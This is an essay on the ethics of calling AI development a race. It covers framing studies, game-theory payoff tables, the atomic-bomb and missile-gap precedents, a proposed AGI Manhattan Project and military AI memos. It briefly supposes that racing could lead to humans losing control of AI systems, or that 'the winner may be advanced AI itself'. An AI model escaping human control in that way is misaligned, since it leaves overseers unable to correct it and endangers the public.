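# The ethics of describing AI development as a race

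## What it means to call AI development a race

Governments and companies that develop artificial intelligence often describe their work as a race. The competitors may be the United States and China, or companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which compete to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Speakers usually go on to claim that the race requires, permits or excuses some action, such as dropping a regulation or releasing a system before finishing the tests.

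The ethics of the race description concerns that second step, specifically whether a rival's existence changes what is right, and how much of the apparent change comes from the rival rather than from the word "race". Researchers have worked on these questions since about 2017, the year China published a national plan for leadership in AI.

### The race frame

A frame is a way of describing a situation that emphasizes some of its features and hides others. In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers argued about Vietnam by comparing it to earlier crises. Some found it "more like Munich", the 1938 conference that appeased Hitler, and wanted to escalate. Others found it "more like Korea", a quagmire to avoid. Both comparisons were misleading but still influenced the decision, according to an essay on metaphors from the Rockefeller Foundation. The choice of comparison was enough to determine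 which facts seemed to matter, even if nobody got a fact about Vietnam wrong.

The race frame describes AI development as a contest with rivals, a leader and a winner. It makes some facts and options stand out and hides others. Calling development a race implies that there is a finish line, that whoever crosses it first wins, and that speed measures how well a competitor is doing. It also implies that one competitor's gain is another's loss, so nobody has a reason to help a struggling rival.

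In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI development has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. Any lead in AI is temporary, they say, because rivals read the papers, copy the products and hire the researchers. The only lasting way to win a military contest of this kind would be to conquer the other side or disable it for good, and few people who talk of winning have said they mean that.

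The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they think AI development could literally be a race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks.) They say a race needs a defined goal, which is why "there is no GDP race". AI would have such a goal if some level of capability gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. Whether any level would do so is an open empirical question. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) thinks the race frame already fits. It calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and says every other state can only choose among forms of dependency. Critics of the frame therefore have to address what the technology can do as well as the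 choice of words.

Even when it is accurate, describing AI development as a race leaves things out. Holland Michel, writing for Chatham House in 2023, observed that the race for AI rewards scale and neglects the rule of law, a free press and education outside the sciences, all of which affect whether a country can use AI well. The race frame also leaves little room to ask whether winning would be good for everyone. Governments consult ranking indexes to learn their position, but Holland Michel found these to be poor measures. One index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, gives ten indicators equal weight, so having an AI strategy counts as much as the national rate of internet use.

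Frames also assign roles. In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone sampled 300,000 words of 2024 talk about AI from the EU, the UK and the US and found four dominant frames, one of which combined a journey with a race. Each frame came with its own account of who is responsible and what the prize is. These accounts are a moral matter because people who accept one have accepted an answer to who owes what to whom.

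### Races, arms races and ordinary competition

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military power in response to each other. Two countries that buy many drones for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) used a standard of this sort to deny that an AI arms race exists. He still warned that states which merely perceive an arms race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe military AI systems.

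Ordinary market competition also differs in that a firm that comes second can still do well, and customers gain from having both firms. Arbel and Tokson think that AI products mostly fit this pattern, because they show few of the network effects (a product growing more useful as more people use it) that let an early leader keep control of a market. They consider an American lead worth having, but different only in degree from a lead in medicines or cars, where governments routinely weigh the benefits of leadership against the harms of lax rules.

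Rivals can also compete over innovation, trying to discover a general technology and put it to use. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes this view of AI, comparing it to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a nuclear device. It would be odd to ask which country won the race for electricity, since some adopted it earlier and better than others, but the others got it too.

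Real AI development mixes all of these. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats a military arms race and a corporate race separately, but puts both under the heading "AI race" on the grounds that states and firms alike feel they must build quickly to survive. When the two are grouped, people can carry over the argument that coming second is too dangerous from missiles, where it makes sense, to chatbots, where coming second may cost a firm some revenue and do a country very little harm.

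### How the description spread

According to Digital Watch's *AI governmental initiatives*, China's 2017 plan aimed for the country to reach the level of the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025, and be a world leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Ten official national strategies, including Germany's, state an aim to lead in AI. Also in 2017, Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) describes that view as commonplace in the world's capitals.

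American officials later made AGI the specific goal of the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates this change to the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when it became a popular view in US policy circles that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. Combined with the existing story about China, these ideas amounted to a strategy of reaching AGI first, almost regardless of the consequences.

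*Mainframes* (2020), a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, looked for a "competition" frame in more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters and two US foreign-policy and defence outlets, *Foreign Affairs* and *Defense One*. The frame included any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, and the study sorted its uses by purpose. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to motivate a change of course, or criticised it. In the United States, the people most often associated with using it to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

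A larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The competition frame occurred 1,702 times, compared with 688 for a world without work, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. More than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four. The largest single source of the competition frame was PR Newswire, a press release distributor, with 380 occurrences, more than a fifth of the total.

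Both studies found that the competition frame peaked as a share of AI coverage in 2015, two years before China's plan. The plan therefore cannot have started the talk of a race, though it did supply a named rival and a date. The number of race stories kept rising after 2015 because AI coverage as a whole was growing. The counts are crude because a program searched for words such as "battle" or "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so an article denying the race could be counted the same as one announcing it. They also stop in 2020, so they don't describe current coverage.

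### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on rhetoric and risk

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), set the terms of the ethical debate. Its central distinction is between the risks of describing AI development as a race and the risks of the race itself. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that the description had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states such as China had announced plans to lead in AI.

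Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh see dangers in the rhetoric of a race, in an actual race, and in winning one. Even if nobody is racing, talk of a winner-takes-all contest can crowd out the slow, inclusive discussion that sound governance requires, and it can start a real race. An actual race is worse. It rewards developers who cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict between the contestants, whether or not anyone wins. Winning is dangerous too, although the race framing presents it as the happy ending. A winner would hold an extraordinary concentration of power, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh can think of more groups they would distrust with it than groups they would trust. Political leadership also changes, so a country that seems a safe winner today may no longer be one by the time it wins.

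They proposed instead describing AI as a shared priority for the global good, with cooperation and responsible development as the marks of progress, and asked researchers to help establish these descriptions. This proposal does not require denying that rivals exist. In a talk the following year, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, listed national strategies, the hunt for talent, business applications and emerging markets as separate competitions, and noted that competition can drive innovation.

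The objection that better words do not slow down a rival who is really racing depends on whether such a rival exists. China is the main candidate, but Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the US-China race for dominance in large part "a fiction", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). According to the passage, Western speakers promote this race almost alone, many of them stand to profit from it, and the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. The profit motive is a reason to be suspicious of these speakers, though they could still be right. It matters more who is racing, because if the real contestants are American firms, their own government could slow all of them at once.

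### Military, economic and cognitive stages

Speakers have described AI development as a race for three different prizes, and their moral claims have grown with the prize. These stages overlap, and one speech can include all three.

At the military stage, the prize is superiority in war. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, has ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems, arguing that "speed wins". According to Arbel and Tokson, he added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend.

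In the economic stage, the prize is industrial leadership. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. The White House's AI Action Plan of the same year has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the bargain behind such statements the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which the public accepts privacy and security risks now in return for a durable lead that will later let the country impose rules from a position of strength.

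In the cognitive stage, rivals compete over who commands the most capable machine intelligence, which they treat as the resource that decides all other contests. In 2024, the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and so "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If he is right, almost any risk seems worth taking to avoid losing. But racing has also become riskier. According to an essay in TIME, one side could get ahead and win a classic arms race, whereas in this one "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

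### Justification, excuse and ethical pressure

Suppose a company releases an AI system after half of its planned safety tests because a competitor is about to release one. The company might offer a justification, arguing that the release was right in the circumstances because the competitor's system is more dangerous and getting in first kept it off the market. Or it might offer an excuse, admitting that the release was wrong but arguing that it is less to blame because its investors would otherwise have pulled out and anyone in its place would have given in. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this distinction famous in 1956, and criminal lawyers use it routinely.

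What should happen next depends on whether the race justifies the release or only excuses it. If the release was justified, other companies in the same position may do the same, and there is nothing to repair. If it was only excusable, it was still wrong. The company may owe something to the people it put at risk, and somebody ought to remove the pressure before it leads to another such release. People can say "We are in a race" as a justification or as an excuse, and they seldom say which they mean. Arbel and Tokson note this ambiguity when they write that a race policy may put laboratories under real pressure or may give them "a convenient alibi".

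In comments to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene called cutting corners on safety "an act of selfishness" because it puts the public at risk for private benefit. That seems right about a firm racing for market share. It is less persuasive against someone who honestly believes that a rival's victory would be a disaster for everybody, including the people endangered by the race. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, an argument from national interest needs only the premise that racing is good for the nation, but a moral argument that counts everyone's interests needs the premise that this nation's victory would be much better *for the world*. The rival must also have a real chance of winning, and racing must reduce that chance by enough to outweigh the danger it adds.

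An excuse requires less than a justification, because an honest and reasonable mistake can be enough. But reasonable people check their beliefs, so officials who never asked whether the rival was racing have a weak excuse. Officials who spread the alarm that later frightened them have an even weaker one.

Ethical pressure is the claimed effect of a rival's existence on what a person, company or state ought to do or may do. The phrase has two senses. In the first, the rival loosens duties: a laboratory that would otherwise have to wait may go ahead, because waiting would leave the field to someone more reckless. The best-known version is the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the dangerous thing anyway. In the second, the rival adds a duty. When competition between two states endangers third parties, each has a duty to find out whether the other would agree to slow down, which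 a state without a rival would not have because it would have nobody to negotiate with.

Both senses can apply at once. A government may be entitled to keep building AI while it offers talks, much as a country may keep its army during disarmament negotiations. But appealing to the first sense while ignoring the second is hard to defend. Anyone who says they must take the risk only because of a rival should be the first to ask whether the rival would stop.

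### The security dilemma and two payoff tables

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. AI is prone to this because a system that finds flaws in a country's own software to repair them could also find flaws in a neighbour's software to exploit them, and an outsider cannot easily tell which purpose it serves. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but software may be harder to verify than traditional military technology, as an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) notes, so misjudging a rival is easier. Racing makes the problem worse because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, it encourages secrecy.

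A self-fulfilling belief is one that becomes true because people act on it. The standard example is a bank run, in which depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Arbel and Tokson think that belief in an AI race works the same way: each country sees the other's accelerated spending as a sign of aggressive intent, and its response then looks like proof to the other. An anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge attributes the power of the arms-race framing more to this effect than to the framing's accuracy.

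Not everyone concludes that slower AI development is safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure who has which capabilities. If the ambiguity is the main danger, there is some reason to get through that period quickly.

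Game theory helps show when beliefs matter. In this example, two states, A and B, can each hold back or race. The first table uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the pro-racing view. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and only the order of the numbers matters, not their exact values.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
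| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because a state certain that its rival will hold back still gets more by racing.

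Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophes such as war or losing control of AI systems. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres, so the leader may never achieve domination. Racing alone now has the same payoff as mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that is correct, but the result is fragile. With these numbers, racing is never worse for A than holding back, and it is better if B races, so racing is still A's better choice if there is any chance that B will race.

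A stronger case for restraint requires that racing alone be worse than mutual restraint, as it would be if a hurried winner had a good chance of losing control of what it had built. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a contest for superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. It is more often called an assurance problem, in which each party would hold back if it were confident that the others would too. Lowering the payoff for racing alone to 2 produces an assurance problem.

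| Assurance problem | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on how likely A thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.6, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6; at *p* = 0.4, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better at every possible *p*.

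Calling AI development a race matters morally because it can help cause one. Suppose the second table is the true one, and A's leaders start out 60 percent confident that B won't race. A year of speeches about B's determination to win lowers their confidence to 40 percent. Neither B nor the technology has changed, but racing is now the sensible choice for A. B sees A racing and races too, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. The speakers helped cause that outcome, and they owed their listeners good evidence before they spoke.

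The players may also misjudge each other's payoffs. A may have the second set of payoffs but be convinced that B has the first. A will then expect B to race regardless, put *p* near zero, and race in self-defence. B may be reasoning about A in the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there was a real risk of this error in 2025. They saw no full race to AGI at that point, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they regard such certainty as unrealistic.

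None of this helps a state whose payoffs really are those in the first table. There, friendlier language might persuade one side to hold back, leaving it with 0 while the other gets 4. Such a state needs either an agreement that changes the payoffs through inspections and penalties, or a long enough future for each side to punish the other's cheating. The threat of racing later can sustain restraint now if the contest goes on indefinitely, but it has no effect if the players believe that one last round before the finish line decides everything.

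When a state wrongly believes that its rival is racing, the mistake is much harder to detect than misplaced trust would be. The rival's reaction to the state's alarm looks just like the racing the state expected, whereas a state that wrongly trusts its rival finds out when the rival pulls ahead.

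## The atomic bomb and the missile gap: two races that were misjudged

The United States has twice raced a rival that was doing far less than Americans feared. During the Second World War, it built an atomic bomb for fear that Germany would build one first, although Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a large effort. In the late 1950s, American generals and senators warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, when it was actually behind. Historians now know roughly what both rivals were doing, so these cases can show when fear of a rival justified taking a risk, and when people could have found out that it no longer did.

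### The fear of a German bomb

The scientists behind the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, had good reason to fear a German bomb. Experiments in Germany in December 1938 led to the discovery of nuclear fission, according to The New York Review of Books, and HistoryNet reports that the Germans began uranium research two years before the Americans. Many of those who pushed hardest for an Allied bomb, such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, were Jewish émigrés from Europe.

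Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, had a specific moral reason for joining the bomb project. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a passage from Rotblat's 1985 essay in which he says he convinced himself that only an Allied bomb, and the threat to retaliate with it, could stop Germany from using one. He never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany. This reasoning justified building a bomb but not using one first, and it held only as long as Germany might get one.

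American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about Germany and assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and might have started earlier. The fear also helped his case for speeding up his own programme, but it seems to have been sincere, and the same memo asked for more intelligence work.

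In the same month that the Americans moved from research on an atomic bomb to production, German officials and physicists estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme. Belfield and Ruhl give this account in their 2022 essay on mistaken arms races in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

### What the Allies learned, and when

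British intelligence was the first to doubt the German programme. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), from the popular history site Military History Now, claims that by the summer of 1942 Britain knew that German heavy water, used in one kind of reactor, was going to only two addresses. At least one was purely academic, which suggested experiments rather than production. That would have been thin evidence for calling off a bomb project, but by the end of 1943 the British had more. Wellerstein describes how easily they could account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and how they saw no sign of industrial work on the scale a bomb would need.

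They told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely, but that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while reports suggested that Germany had enough raw material.

The politicians' language changed before the policy did. According to Wellerstein, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few congressmen in February 1944 that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of them that the project *had been* in a serious race early on. By then the race with Germany justified only the money already spent, but the project continued to spend more.

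In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, chief scientist of an intelligence mission that followed Allied troops across Europe, read captured German papers in Strasbourg. They showed that the Germans had not begun to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs and had never achieved a chain reaction. According to HistoryNet, the German project was about where the American one had been in 1940. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

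### Why the work went on

Rotblat moved to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in early 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, describes a dinner that March at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat stayed for some months because the Germans might still find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The security officers forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

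Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on these grounds, and his story has become something of a parable, but it deserves some caution. He wrote it down four decades later, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in his archive are inconsistent with parts of it. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's "moralistic account", though "no less noble". But the moral question doesn't depend on Rotblat's motives, since many others had also joined because of Germany and lost that reason when he did.

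Rotblat lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying on the bomb project. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat says that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most of the rest were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

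Only the argument about Japan could justify continuing, and though it may have been a good argument, it was a new one. Japan was not a rival in building a bomb, and Rotblat told Makhijani, who writes on nuclear policy, that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese one. The argument for deterring a nuclear-armed Germany therefore does not help in deciding whether to bomb a country without nuclear weapons. Vannevar Bush, the government's senior science administrator, had seen this in 1943, when he told President Roosevelt that the project's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind.

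If a rival is the reason for a project, that reason lapses when the rival drops out. The project may still be worth continuing, but someone has to make the case again. Few people at Los Alamos seem to have tried. In an interview for Web of Stories, a colleague of the physicist Richard Feynman recalled Feynman saying that he and the others were so caught up in the technical work that it never occurred to them to stop when Germany surrendered.

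Groves's remark about the Soviets suggests another way a race can continue after the original rival is gone. If a new opponent can always replace the old one, the argument from rivalry always applies and no longer depends on who the rival is.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, a month after the German surrender, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory sent the government their view of what should happen next. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that "the compelling reason for creating this weapon with such speed was our fear" of what Germany might do. A military censor inked out the next sentence.

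The Franck Report argued that the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. The report did not conclude that the work on the bomb had been wrong or had to stop.

The Franck Report warned mainly about the next race. Scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. Without an international agreement, the report predicted, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration", and other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four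 years after Hiroshima.

Franck and colleagues believed that all the great powers dreaded nuclear war, and that only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. They were describing an assurance problem, though they didn't use the term. They still insisted on inspections, because no country could stake its existence on another's signature. Even if a race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay its start by keeping the bomb secret, because rivals would be more reluctant to enter without knowing that the bomb worked. The government rejected the advice and dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

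### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Commentators recalled the launch in 2025, when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek surprised them. In December 1957, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

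The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but not nearly enough. The table compares their February 1960 estimate and the Air Force's dissent with the number of launchers that later analysis found. The figures come from an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
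| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' forecast for mid-1961, the year that most worried American planners, was 35 to 50 times too high. They had watched the Soviets keep testing their first missile, the SS-6, and expected them to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was cumbersome, needed enormous support facilities, and used fuel that could not stay in it for long. Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few and wait for a better design.

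The evidence improved quickly once the United States had satellites. A satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and photographs from the summer of 1961 showed ICBM complexes under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that the gap was a hoax. In a September estimate, later published by the State Department, the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 turned out to be about right. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

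Belfield and Ruhl relate that Daniel Ellsberg, who advised on nuclear war plans at the time, later put the true count in 1961 at four Soviet ICBMs and about forty American ones. They argue that the American rush was unnecessary for deterrence and brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It is less clear that the rush caused the later Soviet build-up. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites work from the 1970s by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who denied that the United States had instigated the arms race. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

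Several people gained from the error. Air Force generals used it to challenge President Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from senators including Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won a very close election. According to Military Wiki, the CIA director had briefed him and Johnson on the conflicting estimates that July, so Kennedy had reason to know that the experts disagreed. In his defence, even the official estimate predicted a large Soviet force. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also gained, since he had boasted of mass-producing ICBMs when he had almost none.

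However, self-interest is a poor guide to which forecasts were wrong. Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the individual armed services. These services included the Army and Navy, whose forecasts were the lowest and the most accurate.

### Checking that the rival is racing

Both errors lasted because officials gave too little weight to what they had failed to find. The CIA's estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile deployment did not rule it out, and Groves reasoned about Germany in much the same way. This reasoning makes sense for a single hidden site but much less sense for a large programme. Suppose a country has ten missile sites scattered at random, and cameras have covered half of its territory. The chance of having missed any particular site is one half, but the chance of having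 missed all ten is one half to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand.

Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysis, calculated in 1960 that building the missile force forecast for the Soviets would have taken up to 500,000 construction workers. Gaps in the photographs could explain why analysts had missed a launch site, but not why they had seen no sign of such a large construction effort.

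Anyone who risks other people's lives because of a rival therefore has a duty to check that the rival is really racing. The duty is greater for those with the means to look, such as Groves or the CIA, than for a physicist at Los Alamos, and it grows with the harm the race could do. Checking has its own risks. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and its loss ended the flights over the Soviet Union.

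Checking achieves little unless the people in charge have said in advance what evidence would end the race. Wellerstein writes that Groves felt bound to proceed until there was no basis for doubt, a standard that only the conquest of Germany could meet. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, an essay by Lizka on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that individuals write down their reasons for joining a project, and the situations in which they would leave, before starting work. Rotblat had thought through his reasons before he joined, which Lizka believes made it easier for him to act when they no longer applied.

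When that evidence arrives, a government has a duty to stop the project, or at least to stop using the rival to justify it. It may need time to wind the project down, and it may have other reasons to continue. But it cannot fairly let the work go on without anyone asking whether it should, as seems to have happened at Los Alamos.

### When underestimating a rival is worse

There was a serious argument for Groves's caution. Building an unneeded bomb would waste money and effort, but the Allies might have lost the war if Germany had a bomb and they did not. Suppose that losing to a rival who is racing is 20 times as bad as spending the money and effort to race, and that racing is certain to prevent the loss. Racing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 1 in 20. Nobody on the Allied side could reasonably have put the chance of a German bomb programme that low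 in 1942.

Glenn Seaborg, who served on Franck's committee, later defended the project. In Academy of Achievement's *Glenn Seaborg*, he says young people who call the bomb a mistake did not live through the time "when we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler". Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew.

I find this convincing for 1942 and much less so for 1944.

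The threshold was low but not zero, and by late 1944 the captured papers had lowered the estimated chance of a German bomb to near or below that threshold. The harm from racing is also greater than the example allows if it includes the nuclear arms race that Franck's committee foresaw. If that harm is 5 units, racing is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds 1 in 4. High stakes are a reason to spend heavily on finding out the truth, because a mistake in either direction is so harmful.

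### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it as its top recommendation to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission said AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

The commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the lead depending on the technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That comparison covers emerging technologies in general, so it cannot establish that China has a crash programme to build AGI, just as the quality of German physics did not establish that Germany was building a bomb. Compton's inference from capability to intention was excusable in wartime, when there was almost no intelligence to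 go on, but a peacetime commission has more time to look for evidence.

Belfield and Ruhl had warned against this kind of reasoning two years earlier. They accepted that China was a real threat and that some crash programmes are justified, but thought that talk of an "AI gap" ignored American strengths in chips, research and talent. Their assessment of the American lead dates from 2022, so it doesn't show who is ahead now. They also cite a more durable point from the engineer Missy Cummings, that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so lead others to chase abilities that may be unachievable. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength in much the same way, even though he had to hide the absence of launch sites the size of small towns.

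AI would be easier to check in some respects. A crash programme to build AGI would probably need very large data centres and many advanced chips, and both leave traces. Inspectors might therefore be able to rule out a huge secret programme, but they would find it much harder to tell what a known data centre is training, or why.

Congress could still set a stricter requirement than the Manhattan Project's leaders set for themselves. It could make each year's funding depend on a new finding that China was running a comparable programme, and assign that finding to an agency whose budget did not depend on the result.

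## Military AI: arms-race claims about autonomous weapons

In July 2015, AI researchers at a conference in Buenos Aires released an open letter that, like the Franck Report seventy years earlier, tried to prevent an arms race. It called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, also wrote of an "AI arms race", but in a memo ordering the military to adopt AI faster.

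### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) said that humanity had to choose between starting a global AI arms race and preventing one. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the letter by January 2016.

The 2015 open letter "Autonomous Weapons" argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with such weapons, the others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would eventually reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group.

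The signers asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would still have allowed cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose their targets. The signers cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had broadly supported, as evidence that bans can work.

The argument has two weaknesses. If these weapons are as cheap and easy to make as the signers feared, a ban would be valuable but hard to enforce. The signers also thought a race "virtually inevitable" once a major power pushed ahead, so anyone who believes one already has can cite the letter as a reason to hurry. In warning of an arms race, the letter may also have helped to spread the phrase, since it came out in the year when the share of AI coverage that used the competition frame peaked.

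### Hegseth's instructions

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent his memo to the leaders of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It was one of three memos that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, and he gave a speech about them on 12 January. The memo cites an executive order in which President Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI.

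The orders require the military to be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release, and make this a main criterion for buying them. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot impose their own limits. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". According to the Air Force's Air University, he said in the speech that the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks".

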